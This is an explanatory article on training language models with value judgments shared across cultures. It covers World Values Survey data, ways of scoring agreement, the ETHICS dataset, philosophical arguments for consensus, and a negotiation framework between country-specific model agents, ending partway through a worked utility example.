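# Training language models on values that different cultures share

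## What cross-cultural consensus data is and how a model is trained on it

Cross-cultural consensus data consists of value judgments or preferences used to train language models. A developer keeps a judgment or preference because people in several cultures already agree on it, or because they came to agree through a procedure such as negotiation. Researchers use this data as an alternative to single-culture training, in which the judgments come from one country or cultural group. The idea comes as much from survey research as from machine learning, and researchers use the word "consensus" for several kinds of data that can affect a model differently.

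Interviewers for the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of values with national samples, ask people whether violence against others is justifiable, and whether casual sex is. Respondents pick a number from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). As Ramezani and Xu (2023) note in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, people in different countries tend to agree that violence is wrong, but their views on casual sex differ widely.

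Greek and Indonesian respondents agreed more about violence than about casual sex, according to the raw counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), part of the International Household Survey Network's data catalogue. On violence, 90% of Greeks and 69% of Indonesians chose "never", and another 18% of Indonesians chose 2 or 3. On casual sex, 18% of Greeks chose "never" and 29% chose 8, 9 or 10, compared with 82% and 2% of Indonesians.

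The agreement on violence is less uniform than the example suggests. By IHSN's count, only 53% of respondents in the United States answered "never", though 76% answered 1, 2 or 3, so Americans agree more on the direction of the judgment than on its strength. Casual sex divides opinion in some countries but not in others. IHSN reports that 80% of Chinese respondents rule it out altogether, compared with 74% for violence. A developer who sampled only China and Indonesia would find a consensus on both items.

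Suppose instead that the developer has answers from Greece and Indonesia. Here is what different datasets would contain:

| Dataset | Violence against other people | Casual sex |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus data from existing agreement | "Never or hardly ever justifiable" | Nothing: the developer drops the item |
| Consensus data from negotiation | The same judgment | A compromise that Greek and Indonesian participants both accept |
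| Pooled data | All Greek and Indonesian answers | All Greek and Indonesian answers, contradictions included |
| Single-culture data (Greece) | Greek answers, nearly all "never" | Greek answers, spread over the whole scale |

### Three meanings of "consensus training"

To train a model on values that cultures already share, a developer collects judgments from several countries, measures the agreement on each item, and discards the items with too little agreement. The model is then trained on many items about violence and none about casual sex, because countries disagree about casual sex. Its answers about casual sex will depend on its earlier training and on whatever it generalizes from the remaining items.

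Training on negotiated compromises keeps contested subjects in the data. People who disagree, or models standing in for them, follow a procedure that ends in a statement they can all accept. In an invented example, a Greek group and an Indonesian group might agree that adults should decide the disputed matter for themselves and should not press others to approve, though few members of either group may have held that view at the start. The training data therefore depends on who took part and on what the organisers counted as acceptance.

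To train on pooled data, a developer combines answers from many countries and trains the model on all of them, whether or not they agree. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), for example, uses a training set of 100,000 pairs of respondents and survey questions from 12 countries. The data contains disagreement on casual sex, even though people sometimes call the outcome a consensus because many cultures contributed to it.

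Labelling considerably affects what a model learns from pooled data. Ramezani and Xu turned each survey answer into a sentence of the form "A person in [Country] believes [Topic] is [Moral rating]", which lets a model learn that the answer varies with the country. Without the country's name, the training data is only a mixture of answers in which countries with larger samples count for more. The Greek and Indonesian samples together hold 4,400 people, of whom 65% chose "never" for casual sex. With equal weight for each country, the figure would be 50%. The 15-point difference is due entirely to the larger Indonesian sample.

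These kinds of training can give different results, so a finding about one may not apply to the others. Much of the published evidence concerns pooled data. Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on pooled WVS answers, after which its moral scores matched the ratings of individual countries much better. But its correlation with a separate set of moral ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). That set consisted largely of judgments few people dispute, such as that one should not kill, so pooled training had weakened the model on roughly the kind of item that a consensus dataset would keep. The ratings in that set came from 234 English speakers, about half of them in North America and Europe, so they are limited evidence of what humanity shares. Still, the result suggests that pooled and consensus data are not interchangeable.

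### How training changes a model's answers

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one. Nobody selects opinions for the model at this stage, but the text is full of them, and the model becomes better at producing the common ones. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes the result as a statistical starting point that later training shifts towards the opinions in the datasets used at that stage.

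Fine-tuning further adjusts a model's internal numbers after its initial training, using a much smaller set of chosen examples. Consensus training is a form of fine-tuning, and developers can do it in several ways.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. For example, the developer writes a question about violence, pairs it with the answer respondents agree on, and trains the model until it is likely to give that answer. SFT needs an answer for every question, which is hard to provide when respondents disagree.

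Other methods train on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred by an annotator or by a rule based on survey data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Greek and Indonesian annotators would mostly prefer the same responses about violence, so nearly all of those pairs would teach the model the same preference. They would often prefer opposite responses about casual sex. Unless the prompt names the country, those pairs teach the model conflicting preferences, and it moves towards whichever one is more common in the dataset.

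In reinforcement learning from a reward, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, or from a simple rule, such as scoring an answer by how close it is to the one respondents gave. DPO doesn't need the second model, which is much of its appeal.

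Developers often use these methods in sequence. Tulu 3, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* compares four versions of the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 trained on the same survey data: one with SFT, one with DPO, and two with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, each using a different reward. The choice of method is separate from the choice of data, so a model trained with DPO may have learned from either consensus data or pooled data.

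### The World Values Survey, and countries as stand-ins for cultures

Most of the data in this field comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run since 1981. Its seventh wave (2017–2022) is the usual source for both training and testing. According to Liu and colleagues, that wave covered 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and questionnaires in over 50 languages. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page.

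The questions on what is justifiable use a ten-point scale with labels only at the ends. Other questions offer yes or no, a few steps from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or an unordered list. Analysts often group the ten points. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023), for example, treats 8 to 10 as "justifiable", 1 to 3 as "not justifiable" and the rest as "maybe". On that grouping, the share of people who find casual sex justifiable ranges from 1% in South Korea to 48% in Australia.

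Grouping and averaging can hide differences between countries, though. The most common answer in Greece on casual sex is "never", at 18%, just ahead of the midpoint, 5, at 16%. Reducing each country to its most common answer would make Greece and Indonesia appear to agree.

Researchers often compare whole societies using a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from a selection of the World Values Survey's questions. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the map's two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much weight a society gives to religion and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put security first, while the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page says those at the self-expression end put quality of life,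 trust and self-realisation first. The German science news service idw reports that Egypt, Morocco and Qatar lie towards the traditional and survival ends, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. A researcher can place a language model on the same map by having it answer the same questions.

The map shows each society as a single point, and nearly all the studies of consensus training similarly treat each country as one culture. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge that a country does not represent all the cultures inside it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) tries to account for this by sorting ten countries into "single-culture" and "multi-culture" groups, using an index of how ethnically divided each population is.

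Values within a country differ by age as well as ethnicity. King's College London found that 66% of people aged 18 to 24 in the United Kingdom find casual sex justifiable, compared with 19% of those over 65. That 47-point gap is the same as the gap between South Korea and Australia. Views also change quickly. The overall British share rose from 27% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, within a single survey wave. In this literature, "agreement across cultures" nearly always means agreement between national samples in particular years.

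### How far models' answers lie from those of different countries

Researchers train models on cross-cultural consensus data because models' answers fit some countries better than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared five GPT-family models with international survey data and found all five closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Psychologists call such populations WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

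Newer models show a milder version of the same pattern. Liu and colleagues put 144 WVS opinion questions to a range of models and had each one state its answer as percentages over the options. They scored how closely those percentages matched those of each country's respondents, with 1 for identical distributions. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. With those scores, its answers to a ten-point question would have to move by about one point on average to match Americans' answers, and by about two to match Egyptians'.

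DeepSeek-R1 was developed in China, but with English prompts it scored lower for China (0.817) than for Germany (0.854). Liu and colleagues suspect that the abundance of English and Spanish text online explains much of the pattern, but Slovakia and Mongolia also scored surprisingly well, so the amount of text in a language cannot fully explain it.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS questions to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They compared the answers with those of respondents in 13 combinations of country and language. When the prompt named no country, the average gap between a model's English answer and the human answers was between 0.31 and 0.37, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible distance).

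That result is less bad than it sounds, because each model gave only one answer per question, and one answer cannot match the answers of people who disagree with each other. In the Greek data, even the best single answer on casual sex (a 5) would leave a gap of about 0.28 by this kind of measure, while the best answer on violence (a 1) would leave only 0.02.

When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a given country would answer, its gap shrank from 0.343 to 0.270. At least 0.073 of the original gap was therefore avoidable, and the model evidently had information about other countries that its default answers did not reflect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 0.312 to 0.293. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions stayed difficult.

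A prompt that names a country works only when someone knows which country to name, and it moves the model towards that country. It doesn't improve the default answers a model gives when the prompt doesn't identify the user, or when its readers come from many countries at once. Those answers are the natural target of consensus training.

Models' defaults already vary in ways that developers did not plan. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. After adjusting for task, topic and the values that users expressed, the company found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of its quality. Anthropic did not compare these leanings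 with any country's survey answers, so the findings are not evidence of a Western skew. The company does not yet know which features of the training data cause the variation, or how much of it is desirable.

Consensus data would be an improvement if a model trained on it did better, for people in many countries, than the same model trained on one culture's data. A model with no fine-tuning is too easy a comparison, because any fine-tuning on survey answers may make a model better at survey questions. The effect should also reach topics that were absent from training. Agreed items cluster on subjects like violence, where models need little help, and a method that improved only those answers would not improve answers about casual sex or most of what people argue about.

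## Deciding what counts as agreement, and whether to aim at it

A developer who wants to train a model on values that cultures already share has to decide how much agreement is enough. Survey respondents are rarely unanimous, so the developer needs to score the agreement on each item and discard items that score below a cut-off. Social psychologists have long had the same problem. Conway and Schaller (1998), in *Methods for the Measurement of Consensual Beliefs Within Groups*, weighed the strengths and weaknesses of measures based on averages, percentages, spread, correlation and clustering. The choice of measure affects what a model learns, because a developer using one reasonable measure may keep different items from the same survey than a developer using another.

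### Averages, majorities and products

The simplest way to measure agreement is to compare countries' averages. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses a version of this to compare models with survey respondents. For each question with a clear "for" and "against" side, it scores a country by the weighted share of its respondents who are for. A developer could keep the questions on which those shares are close together. But countries can have identical shares even when the people in each are evenly split, as when half the people in every country favour a policy. Average ratings have the same problem. A country averages 5.5 on a ten-point scale whether its respondents split evenly between 5 and 6 or between 1 and 10.

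Another option is to find each country's majority answer and count how many countries share it. This gives every country one vote and is easy to explain, but it treats narrow and overwhelming majorities alike. For example, 53% of respondents in the United States and 90% in Greece said violence against others is never justifiable, yet the two countries would count equally.

Group-aware consensus uses the size of each majority. It comes from Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the recipe. For each group, add 1 to the number of "agree" votes and 2 to the total number of votes, then divide. Multiply the results for all the groups:

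Score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (total votes + 2)

The added votes keep small groups from producing extreme rates. A group whose five members all agree counts as 6/7, or 86%, and a group that has not voted counts as 50%. In a national sample of 1,000 people, the adjustment changes almost nothing.

Suppose a developer has large samples from three countries and two statements to score. Agreement with the "uneven" statement is 90%, 80% and 40%. Agreement with the "even" statement is 72%, 70% and 68%.

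| Score | Uneven statement (90, 80, 40) | Even statement (72, 70, 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Countries with a majority in favour | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lowest agreement in any country | 40% | 68% |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The two statements have the same average agreement. Group-aware consensus ranks the even one higher because it multiplies the groups' agreement rates, so one low rate pulls down the whole result. The Computational Democracy Project intended a single small group united against a statement to be able to keep it from scoring well, even if every other group is unanimously in favour. Whether the even statement is the better consensus depends on what the developer wants to avoid. No country has a majority against it, but about three people in ten disagree with it in every country.

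The score can also be the lowest approval rate in any group. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses this to pick out statements with support across a population. In the example it gives the same ranking as the product, but the two can differ when groups are of unequal size. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) imagine a population split 70/30 between two groups, and a statement that 60% of all people approve. If both groups approve it at the same rate, the product is 0.36. If everyone in the small group approves it but only 43% of the large group does, the product rises to 0.43, while the lowest rate falls from 60% to 43%. So among statements with the same overall approval, the product can give a higher score to one that lacks majority approval in the largest group. A developer who combines large and small countries should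 probably check the lowest rate as well.

All of these scores depend on how people are divided into groups. Polis groups participants by their voting patterns and considers only divisions into two to five groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), which analyzes 119 Polis conversations, points out that Polis therefore cannot conclude that everyone belongs to one group. Developers who work with survey data usually treat each country as a group, which avoids arbitrary clusters but misses divisions within countries, such as the 47-point gap between young and old Britons on casual sex.

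Blair and colleagues propose a method that avoids choosing a single grouping. To score a statement, they use each of the other statements to divide people into those who approve of it and those who don't, then check whether the statement being scored has support on both sides. The final score is the average over all these divisions. A judgment that religious and secular people both accept would score well, even if the data didn't record religion. The method needs each person's individual answers, which the WVS provides, but the team tested it on French election data and Polis votes rather than on a survey of values.

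### How the cut-off and the choice of countries change the data

In the three-country example, a cut-off of 0.25 keeps both statements, 0.30 keeps only the even one, and 0.35 keeps neither. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these values. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used group-aware consensus to select principles for a model. They chose a cut-off of 0.723 because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the developer's existing list.

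A cut-off chosen for one number of groups also doesn't work for another. Huang and colleagues had two groups, so 0.723 corresponds to about 85% agreement in each. With ten groups at 85%, the product is only 0.20, and with the 66 countries and regions of the WVS's seventh wave it is about 0.00002. Every added country lowers the score, even if its people agree as strongly as everyone else. Taking the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of groups, solves this by turning the score back into a typical agreement rate.

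The choice of countries has a larger effect, as the survey counts from IHSN's data catalogue show. The table gives the group-aware consensus for answering "never justifiable".

| Countries in the sample | Violence against other people | Casual sex |
|---|---|---|
| China and Indonesia | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| China, Indonesia and Greece | 0.46 | 0.12 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, both judgments pass in the two-country sample, and the condemnation of casual sex appears to have the stronger consensus. Adding Greece drops that judgment below the cut-off. Adding the United States as well lowers the score for violence to 0.24, so the developer would discard that judgment too.

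The developer could keep the item on violence by counting answers 1 to 3 as agreement, rather than only 1. The four-country score would then be at least 0.44. But the agreed judgment would change from "never justifiable" to "never or hardly ever justifiable", and the training data would have to use the weaker wording. Two teams that define agreement differently could both report training on shared values from the same survey, yet have few items in common.

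### Cultural consensus theory

The scores above treat each item separately. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder set out in 1986, uses the pattern of answers across many items to estimate what a group believes when the researcher has no answer key. *The Interval Consensus Model* explains that the method assumes the respondents belong to one group and share knowledge of the subject, though some may know more than others.

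Marking an exam without the answers is a useful comparison. If students give the same answers without copying, they have probably learned the same material. The students who agree most with the rest are probably the best informed, so their answers should count for more in reconstructing the key. The analysis goes as follows:

1. The researcher puts the answers in a table, with a row for each respondent and a column for each question.
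2. For every pair of respondents, the researcher calculates how strongly their answers correlate.
3. A factor analysis finds the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible, then the next most important pattern, and so on. A number called an eigenvalue measures how much each pattern accounts for.
4. Each respondent gets a "competence" score, normally between 0 and 1, for how closely they follow the main pattern.
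5. The estimated key is the average answer to each question, weighted by competence.

Suppose three people rate an action 2, 2 and 8, and their competence scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The plain average is 4, but the average weighted by competence is 2.3, because the rating of 8 gets little weight.

Researchers usually want the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second before they accept that a group shares a single answer key. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, for example, applied this rule to food preferences. A lower ratio suggests that the group has more than one "correct" set of answers, according to *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*. Negative competence scores are another warning sign, and *Physician professionalism* allowed no more than about 5% of scores to be negative in each group of doctors it compared.

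A developer assembling cross-cultural data could use this test to check whether one key fits both Greek and Indonesian answers on sexual morality before averaging them. But passing the test doesn't establish that people give the same answers, because correlation measures whether two people's answers rise and fall together and ignores their level. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 for three actions correlate perfectly with ratings of 4, 6 and 8, though they differ by three points each time.

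The weighting is also harder to defend for morality than for factual knowledge. A villager who is wrong about which plant treats a fever probably knows less about plants, but a person who rejects the common view of divorce may have thought about it more than their neighbours and still gets the same low score as someone who answered carelessly. *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research* states that the theory defines the culturally correct answer as the one most people give, so a high competence score is evidence that a person is typical.

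### Where models agree more than people do

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Krishna Pothugunta and John Lalor applied the theory to 146 WVS questions on 12 subjects. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). The chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups ranges from about 1% in Japan to 66% in Peru.

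For each country, ten language models were asked how someone from there would answer, using six wordings of the prompt, which gave 60 simulated respondents per country. One answer key was then estimated from the human answers and another from the models' answers. *Consensus consistency* is the share of questions on which the two keys match after rounding to the nearest point on the scale.

They also compared how strongly each set of respondents followed its own main pattern. They took the share of variation that the first factor explains among the models and subtracted the corresponding share among the people. A positive difference means the models agreed with each other more than the people did. The table shows six of the subjects, with the figure for the less diverse countries first in each pair.

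| Subject | Consensus consistency | Models' agreement minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 0.80 / 1.00 | +0.18 / +0.17 |
| Corruption | 0.88 / 0.80 | +0.12 / +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 / 0.36 | +0.15 / +0.20 |
| Economic values | 0.32 / 0.28 | +0.08 / +0.14 |
| Ethical values and norms | 0.50 / 0.34 | −0.22 / −0.10 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 / 0.44 | −0.31 / −0.03 |

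Models agreed with each other more than people did on eight of the 12 subjects in the less diverse countries and on ten in the more diverse ones. On religion and corruption, the models mostly matched the answers people agreed on but varied too little around them. On science and technology, they agreed with each other on answers that often differed from the human ones. A developer who used models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents would find a consensus on science and technology that people in those countries do not have.

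On questions about ethical values, the models agreed with one another less than people did, and their consensus answers matched people's on at most half the questions. This weakens the case for using models to generate consensus data, since such data should contain moral judgments.

Part of the models' extra agreement probably comes from the design. Cultural consensus theory assumes that respondents answer independently, but 60 simulated respondents made from ten models, several from the same families, are less independent than 60 strangers. The corruption questions also have four possible answers while the science questions have ten, so two answer keys match more easily on corruption. The effect of ethnic diversity was weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, it clearly affected the gap in agreement only for happiness and well-being, where the questions are about experiences such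 as going without food.

Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed models and people together, and found that some models had higher competence scores than the average person on several subjects. They warn against reading this as superior cultural knowledge. Typical answers raise the score, so a model that always gives them will beat most people, because few people are typical on every question.

The study involved no fine-tuning, so it is not evidence about any kind of consensus training. It also measured agreement within each country and did not test for a key that all ten countries shared.

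### The ETHICS dataset

An early attempt to train models on widely shared judgments shows how much depends on whom the developer asks. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In the part on everyday morality, a narrator describes an action and the model predicts whether it was clearly wrong. The dataset labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it.

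The team kept only examples on which people already agreed. For justice, duties and everyday morality, five workers relabelled each example, and the team kept it if at least four gave the same label. For virtues, all three workers had to agree. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team required at least 100 votes, with 95% or more for the same verdict.

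Five workers is a small sample for judging whether a population agrees. If 60% of people think an action is wrong and 40% don't, at least four of five randomly chosen workers will give the same label about 42% of the time. In about a fifth of those cases, they will agree on the minority's view. The team reduced this risk by avoiding divisive topics, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, from the start.

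The team hired English-speaking writers and annotators from the United States, Canada and Great Britain through Amazon's online labour platform, Mechanical Turk. For well-being, these workers ranked how pleasant events were from the viewpoint of a typical American. ETHICS therefore relies on existing agreement, but only among people from three closely related countries.

In their one check outside those countries, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short everyday-morality example in the test set. The workers' majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the team suspected that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches.

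This is encouraging, but the check could find only one kind of problem: supposedly shared judgments that the Indian workers didn't share. The workers saw only examples that had already passed the filter, so they couldn't add judgments that are obvious in India but disputed in the United States, or that no American would think to write down. A dataset written by Indian authors and checked by American workers might also have had a high match rate, but with quite different contents. The check covered only one additional country and one of the dataset's five parts.

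### The case for aiming at consensus

Whether a model should follow what people agree on is a separate question from how to score agreement. The main philosophical argument for following it comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live, however carefully they think. He proposed that they could still share a political system through an "overlapping consensus", in which they accept the same principles for a limited purpose, each for their own reasons. One citizen might support freedom of religion because she believes God wants sincere worship, and another because he thinks governments are poor judges of theology.

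Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies the idea to AI. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore argues that the task is to choose principles fairly, in a way that people with different moral outlooks can endorse.

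Gabriel's first candidate for values that different cultures share is human rights. Most people accept a right to some protection against physical violence, and perhaps some claim to food, shelter, health care and education. Supporters have drawn on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions of thought to justify human rights. Gabriel prefers a global consensus to a separate one for each country, partly because some societies widely support practices that harm people, and partly because advanced AI may be hard to divide along national borders.

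In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) connect the idea more closely to training data. They worry that models may force the values of a small group of developers onto society. Among several possible remedies, they suggest extracting common values by comparing people's judgments across cultures, using the World Values Survey (WVS) or the similar Schwartz Value Survey, but they don't specify how to do this.

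Agreement in a survey is not yet an overlapping consensus, though, because WVS interviewers ask for people's own moral verdicts, while Rawls and Gabriel are concerned with rules for a shared institution or technology. A person's views on the two can differ. An Indonesian who thinks casual sex is never justifiable might still prefer an AI model that answers a stranger's question about contraception without a lecture. To find out, someone would have to ask people how a model should behave.

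Gabriel thought talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature. A real one would have to span cultures, give concrete guidance, and last after people had seen the principles in practice. Survey data does fairly well on the first requirement, and better than the published codes of AI ethics. Companies wrote the largest share of those codes, which tended to come from richer countries. Survey data does worse on guidance, and it cannot show whether people would still endorse a model's behaviour after living with it.

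### Objections and replies

**Shared beliefs can be wrong.** Slavery once had defenders in many cultures. Gabriel argues that what people do or believe does not determine what they ought to do, so training AI on existing choices is not enough to make it ethical. Cultural consensus theory cannot identify shared moral errors because it defines the right answer as the common one.

A defender of consensus can reply that every other source of values is fallible too, including the developer's own judgment and the opinions of a single country. Agreement between traditions that start from different premises is also some evidence that a value is right, because otherwise all of them would have to have made the same mistake. This evidence is weaker than a count of countries suggests, since many countries share a religion, a colonial history or the same media. The reply is a good defense of consensus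 against single-culture training, which is also fallible and has fewer checks. It is a weaker reason to follow a consensus when there is a good argument against it. Because a consensus can be wrong, developers also have a reason to keep some limits, such as basic rights, that a majority cannot remove.

**Agreement on general words can hide disagreement about cases.** Gabriel describes a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what those principles meant. Some people think fairness applies only to procedures, while others think it also covers who gains and who loses. Gabriel asks whether such terms are "placeholders" that conceal the disagreement.

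Human rights present the same difficulty, because one right often has to give way to another. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right and tested 11 models on them in eight languages. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones. Most also approved of restrictions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The most extreme case was GPT-3.5, now outdated, whose average rating rose from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi, on a scale where 5 is strong endorsement. Machine translation may account for some of the variation. The study did not test consensus training, but it shows that a list of rights does not settle when one of them should give way.

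General principles are not necessarily neutral. For *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had experts define 158 principles based on well-known theories of human values. Putting these principles in the prompt moved models' answers away from traditional authority and towards the self-expression end of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The researchers tested the principles in Chinese and English and in three national contexts (China, the United States and Portugal), and state that these tests do not establish that the principles are culturally universal.

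One way to answer this objection is to measure agreement on specific cases. ETHICS did so, and its examples leave much less room for interpretation than "be fair". WVS questions are somewhere in between. "Violence against other people" is more concrete than "harm", but respondents may still disagree about self-defence, policing or smacking a child. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to be careful about turning survey items into training examples than to give up on consensus. However, collecting judgments on cases from people in many countries is expensive, and they will probably agree on fewer cases than principles.

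Filtering out disputed items tends to leave those on which models need the least help. Gabriel finds a similar trade-off in human rights. Duties not to harm people have wide support but give little guidance about what to do, while duties to provide for people give more guidance but have less support.

ETHICS gives some evidence that the missing items matter. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 stories on which Reddit users had split roughly evenly, and checked whether their models were less certain about these than about clear cases. On a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. The models had learned to give verdicts but were poor at recognizing when people disagree. These were small models from 2020 or earlier, and Anwar and colleagues cite later work in which most language models expressed high uncertainty in very ambiguous situations.

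Defenders can reply, fairly convincingly, that scoring every item for agreement also identifies the contested ones without extra work. A developer can use those to train the model to recognise disagreement and describe the main positions. Even a small shared core may also be worth having, because it limits what a model will do for anyone. Only testing can show whether training on the core improves answers to questions outside it.

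**Models should represent differences instead of removing them.** On this pluralist view, a person who asks about arranged marriage is better off with an account of how various people see it than with the few statements they would all accept. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) describes a dataset that lists the values, rights and duties that might bear on a situation. When 612 annotators judged the lists for 100 situations, they agreed with the listed considerations 81% of the time on average, but reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. Even a list designed to include many viewpoints leaves some out, so pluralists also have to choose which ones to include.

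The 81% figure is also some evidence that the two positions are closer than they seem. People may accept many of the same considerations and differ mainly over how to weigh them. A more practical reply to the pluralists is that a model cannot always present several views. If someone asks for help in secretly reading a partner's messages, the model has to help or decline, and describing the debate instead amounts to declining. Consensus is a more plausible guide for choices like that than for questions about what people believe, where an accurate answer has to include the disagreement. The pluralists' worry would be most serious if training a model to act on consensus made it worse at reporting how people differ.

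## Producing agreement where cultures start apart

Where cultures disagree, a developer can replace their opposing answers with a negotiated compromise. People could negotiate it, but the main attempt to do this across cultures used language models instead.

### A model for each country

In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Peking University first built eight agents, each a language model fine-tuned to answer like people from one country. The countries were Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. Each represents a region of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For example, Iraq represents the African-Islamic group and Thailand represents West and South Asia.

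The training examples came from the World Values Survey (WVS). If 70% of a country's respondents chose an option, about 70% of the examples for that question supported it. A language model expanded each survey answer into an open question with a reply of two or three paragraphs, then checked that the reply still expressed the original values. This gave about 150,000 examples across the eight countries, which the team used to fine-tune Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Up to this point, the method is the same as training on a single culture, repeated for each of the eight countries.

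The team thinks the agents represent their countries well, but some of their scores are odd. On a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose scales normally run from 0 to 100, the Danish agent scored −62 for acceptance of unequal power and 138 for competitiveness and material ambition. The Iraqi agent scored 97 for individualism and the American one only 50, although the team's prompt for the American agent describes its culture as individualistic. If an agent misrepresents its country, any compromise it reaches will misrepresent that country too.

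The team took its topics from questions in the WVS and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Survey, removing those with worldwide agreement and rewriting the rest as debates. The remaining 457 cover subjects such as family roles, religion and national security.

### How a negotiation works

Two agents negotiate at a time. Each has a list of guidelines on the topic, such as "Respect personal autonomy", with a reason and an explanation attached. Each guideline also has a weight for how much the agent emphasises it, and an agent's weights add up to 1. The procedure is an adaptation of Policy-Space Response Oracles, an algorithm for games with too many possible strategies to list:

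1. Each agent starts with a few guidelines that express its culture's core values, all with equal weight.
2. A program scores the guidelines against the other side's and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of weights at which neither agent could raise its own score by changing only its own weights.
3. The program blends these weights with equal weights, so that no guideline disappears, and puts the result into words. Each agent then states its position.
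4. Each agent looks for gaps in the other's position and drafts several new guidelines. It adds the one with the highest expected score to its list if that raises its score.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until neither agent finds a guideline worth adding. The final weights are the "consensus".

The score, or utility, has three parts. *Consistency* is how similar a new guideline is to the agent's opening one. *Acceptance* is its average similarity to the other side's guidelines, weighted by the other side's emphasis. *Novelty* is 1 minus its similarity to the closest of the agent's own earlier guidelines. The team weighted the parts 5:5:2, so on a scale from 0 to 1:

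Utility = (5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty) / 12

One of the published negotiations is about whether parents should have full control over their children's upbringing. The American agent opens with "Respect personal autonomy" and later proposes "Respect diverse family models". Suppose the new guideline has a similarity of 0.6 to the opening one and 0.5 to the agent's only other guideline. Suppose also that the Iraqi agent has two guidelines, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and that the new proposal has similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 to them. Then:

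- Consistency = 0.6
- Acceptance = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65
- Novelty = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4
- Utility = (3 + 3.25 + 0.8) / 12 = 0.59

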